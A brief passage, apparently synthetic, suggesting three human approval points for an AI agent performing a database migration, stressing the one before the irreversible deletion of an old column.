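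For this migration, three approvals might be enough: after the trial on the copy, after the first live batch, and before the agent deletes the old column. They would take the engineer a few minutes if each came with a short list of checks and results. The last approval matters most, because deleting the column removes the easiest way to undo a mistake.
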